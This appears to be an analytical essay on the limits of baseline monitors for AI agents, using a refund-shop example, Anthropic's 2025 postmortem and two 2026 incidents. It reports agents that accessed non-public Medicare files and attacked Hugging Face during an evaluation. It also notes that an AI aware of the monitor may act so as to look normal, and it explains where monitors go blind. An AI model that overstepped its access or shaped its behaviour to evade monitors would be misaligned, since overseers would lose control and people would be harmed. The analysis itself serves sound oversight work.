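A monitored agent can act in places its trace doesn't cover. Suppose the refund agent asks a courier's agent whether a parcel arrived. The shop's trace contains the question and the answer. If the courier's agent looked up the wrong parcel, that mistake is in the courier's logs, and the refund session looks normal.

This kind of delegation appears to be common. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点*, a Japanese news report, covers an October 2026 survey by another vendor, Salt Security, of professionals at more than 380 organisations. About 77% said their agents call other agents or tools that in turn call further services. Only 12.5% could follow every agent's work from first instruction to final result. More than 60% needed hours or days of manual work to find out what a given agent had done the day before.

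Short-lived agents are particularly hard to follow. In Help Net Security, the security chief of a software company described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may have the network traffic from those 30 seconds and still be unable to tell which agent produced it. Without that link, the monitor cannot select the right baseline.

A monitor can also miss faults when logs are split across systems. The refund shop might keep tool calls, payments and customer messages in three separate systems. A monitor that reads only the tool calls could learn a stable baseline but never receive the field that would have revealed a fault. Missing records can also become part of the baseline. If the payment system loses 5% of its records from the first day, sessions with no recorded payment will look ordinary, including those in which the agent promised a refund and never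 sent it. The sequence numbers in Sharif's proposed event format would reveal a lost event, but only in systems that adopt the format.

Some data is deliberately withheld from monitors because of privacy rules. Rao and colleagues cite research noting that activity logs may contain personal data, which a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Google's service requires the contents of prompts and responses for enrolment, so a clinic that chose not to store its patients' messages couldn't enrol its agent. That choice may well be right for the patients, but the clinic would then need a monitor that can work from tool names and times alone, which would detect fewer kinds of fault.

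Even where the data exist, they may be spread across several organisations. Rao and colleagues report that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, and that a developer may not know how customers use its model unless they share that information. The division might look like this for the refund agent.

| Organisation | What it can observe | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
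| Model provider | Prompts, answers and activations | Whether the customer's claim was honest |
| Software company | Tool calls at every shop | Activations, or a manager's email that suspends a rule |
| Shop | Complaints, disputed payments and its own rules | Activations, or the same fraud at other shops |

Suppose a new model version makes the agent grant refunds based on photographs of the wrong product. The provider could compare activations before and after the update, but has no reason to consider these refunds wrong. The shop discovers the error when it opens the returned parcels, but can't examine the model. Someone has to pass information between them, but participants told Rao and colleagues that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Being more open would also expose some companies to legal claims or reveal their trade secrets.

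### Failures that look normal

Complete traces from every agent would still leave failures that a baseline monitor can't distinguish from ordinary work.

Some faults are already present while the monitor learns. Suppose the refund agent has always skipped the policy check in 5% of sessions, and the shop sets a threshold that flags the highest-scoring 1% of calibration sessions. Even if the sessions without a policy check have the highest scores of all, they fill that top 1% and four times as much again below it. The monitor can flag at most

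1% / 5% = 20%

of them. In general, if a fault occurs in a share f of the sessions and the monitor flags a share α of all sessions, its recall for that fault can't exceed α/f while the fault stays equally common. At 0.5%, the limit disappears, and at 30% the monitor misses at least 29 in every 30 cases. The commoner the fault, the smaller the share of cases that the monitor can flag. A fault that starts later can reach the same position if a rolling baseline slowly absorbs it.

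The simplest remedy is for someone to read the baseline before the monitor uses it. A manager who learns that the agent opens the policy before only 95% of refunds would probably ask about the other 5%. This works for tool counts and transition probabilities, which people can read, but not for an autoencoder. A written rule that requires the policy check works with either kind of baseline, because it doesn't depend on what the agent usually does.

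Other failures cause harm through actions that are ordinary in every recorded respect. Suppose a customer asks whether a heater is safe to use after a small fire, and the agent wrongly replies that it is. The session contains one order lookup and one reply of normal length, so no count, order or duration reflects the error. An embedding of the reply might not help either, since the agent has correctly told hundreds of customers that their heaters were safe. A judge could catch the error if it had the safety notice for that heater model. Otherwise, the first evidence might be a complaint, which will be in a different system and may arrive weeks later.

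Harm can also be spread across so many sessions that no single one contains a detectable problem. Rao and colleagues quote a question from earlier research about how to record harm that falls on thousands of people and may be unobservable in any individual case. Suppose the refund agent rejects 10% of claims from most customers but 12% from customers whose names suggest they are immigrants. Every rejection may include a plausible reason, so a reviewer could not detect the difference by reading any one of them.

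The pattern appears only when the two groups are compared. The shop needs about 3,800 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It handles 10,000 sessions a month, so it could have enough within a month or two if the smaller group is reasonably large. But the shop probably doesn't record its customers' backgrounds, and may not be allowed to. A company with thousands of deployments can compare totals across many sessions, but this helps only if somebody has chosen the right groups. If the difference has existed since the agent's first day, it is also part of the baseline.

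An AI system or an attacker aware of the monitor may also behave so as to look normal, which few evaluations test.

### How people noticed three real incidents

In 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains in unusual detail why the company took weeks to find them.

| Fault | Began | Main effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
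| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Deployed September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Unexpected characters, such as Thai in an English answer, and obvious errors in code | September 2 |
| Errors in choosing the next token | Late August | Likely tokens sometimes dropped from consideration | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

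Users noticed the problem first and began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports had become so frequent and persistent that the company opened an investigation, which uncovered all three faults. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company didn't immediately connect them with the change.

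Anthropic was already checking these models with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and it released changes to small groups first. These checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a fault mid-task might leave the final result intact. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and follow-up requests tended to return to the same faulty server. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others had none, which made the reports seem contradictory.

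The first fault also sent only 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers in early August, so a check of 250 requests would have included about two of them. Mei and colleagues report that their test for substituted models works when 10% of requests go to the wrong model. The test would probably have missed the fault in early August. It might have detected the fault in the worst hour, on August 31, if the faulty servers' answers differed from normal ones as much as another model's would.

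Missing data also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers they needed to reproduce a fault. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and plans to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers. It has also added a rule that tests for unexpected characters, a fault people have already encountered.

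The account shows how much a company can depend on its users to detect a fault in a system that it already tests in several ways. The account doesn't mention whether a learned baseline monitor was running, so it isn't evidence that such monitors fail on faults like these.

In two incidents in 2026, agents acted on other organisations' systems. In June, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal, and OpenAI learned of it in August. From July 11 to 13, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to a technical report it released in August.

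These dates don't establish what monitoring was in place, so neither incident is evidence for or against baseline monitors. But the agents in the July attack were part of an evaluation, so an inventory limited to agents that serve customers would have left them out. The June case is relevant to how long an operator should keep its records. If the refund shop deleted its traces after 30 days and learned in August that something had gone wrong in June, the session's trace would already be gone.
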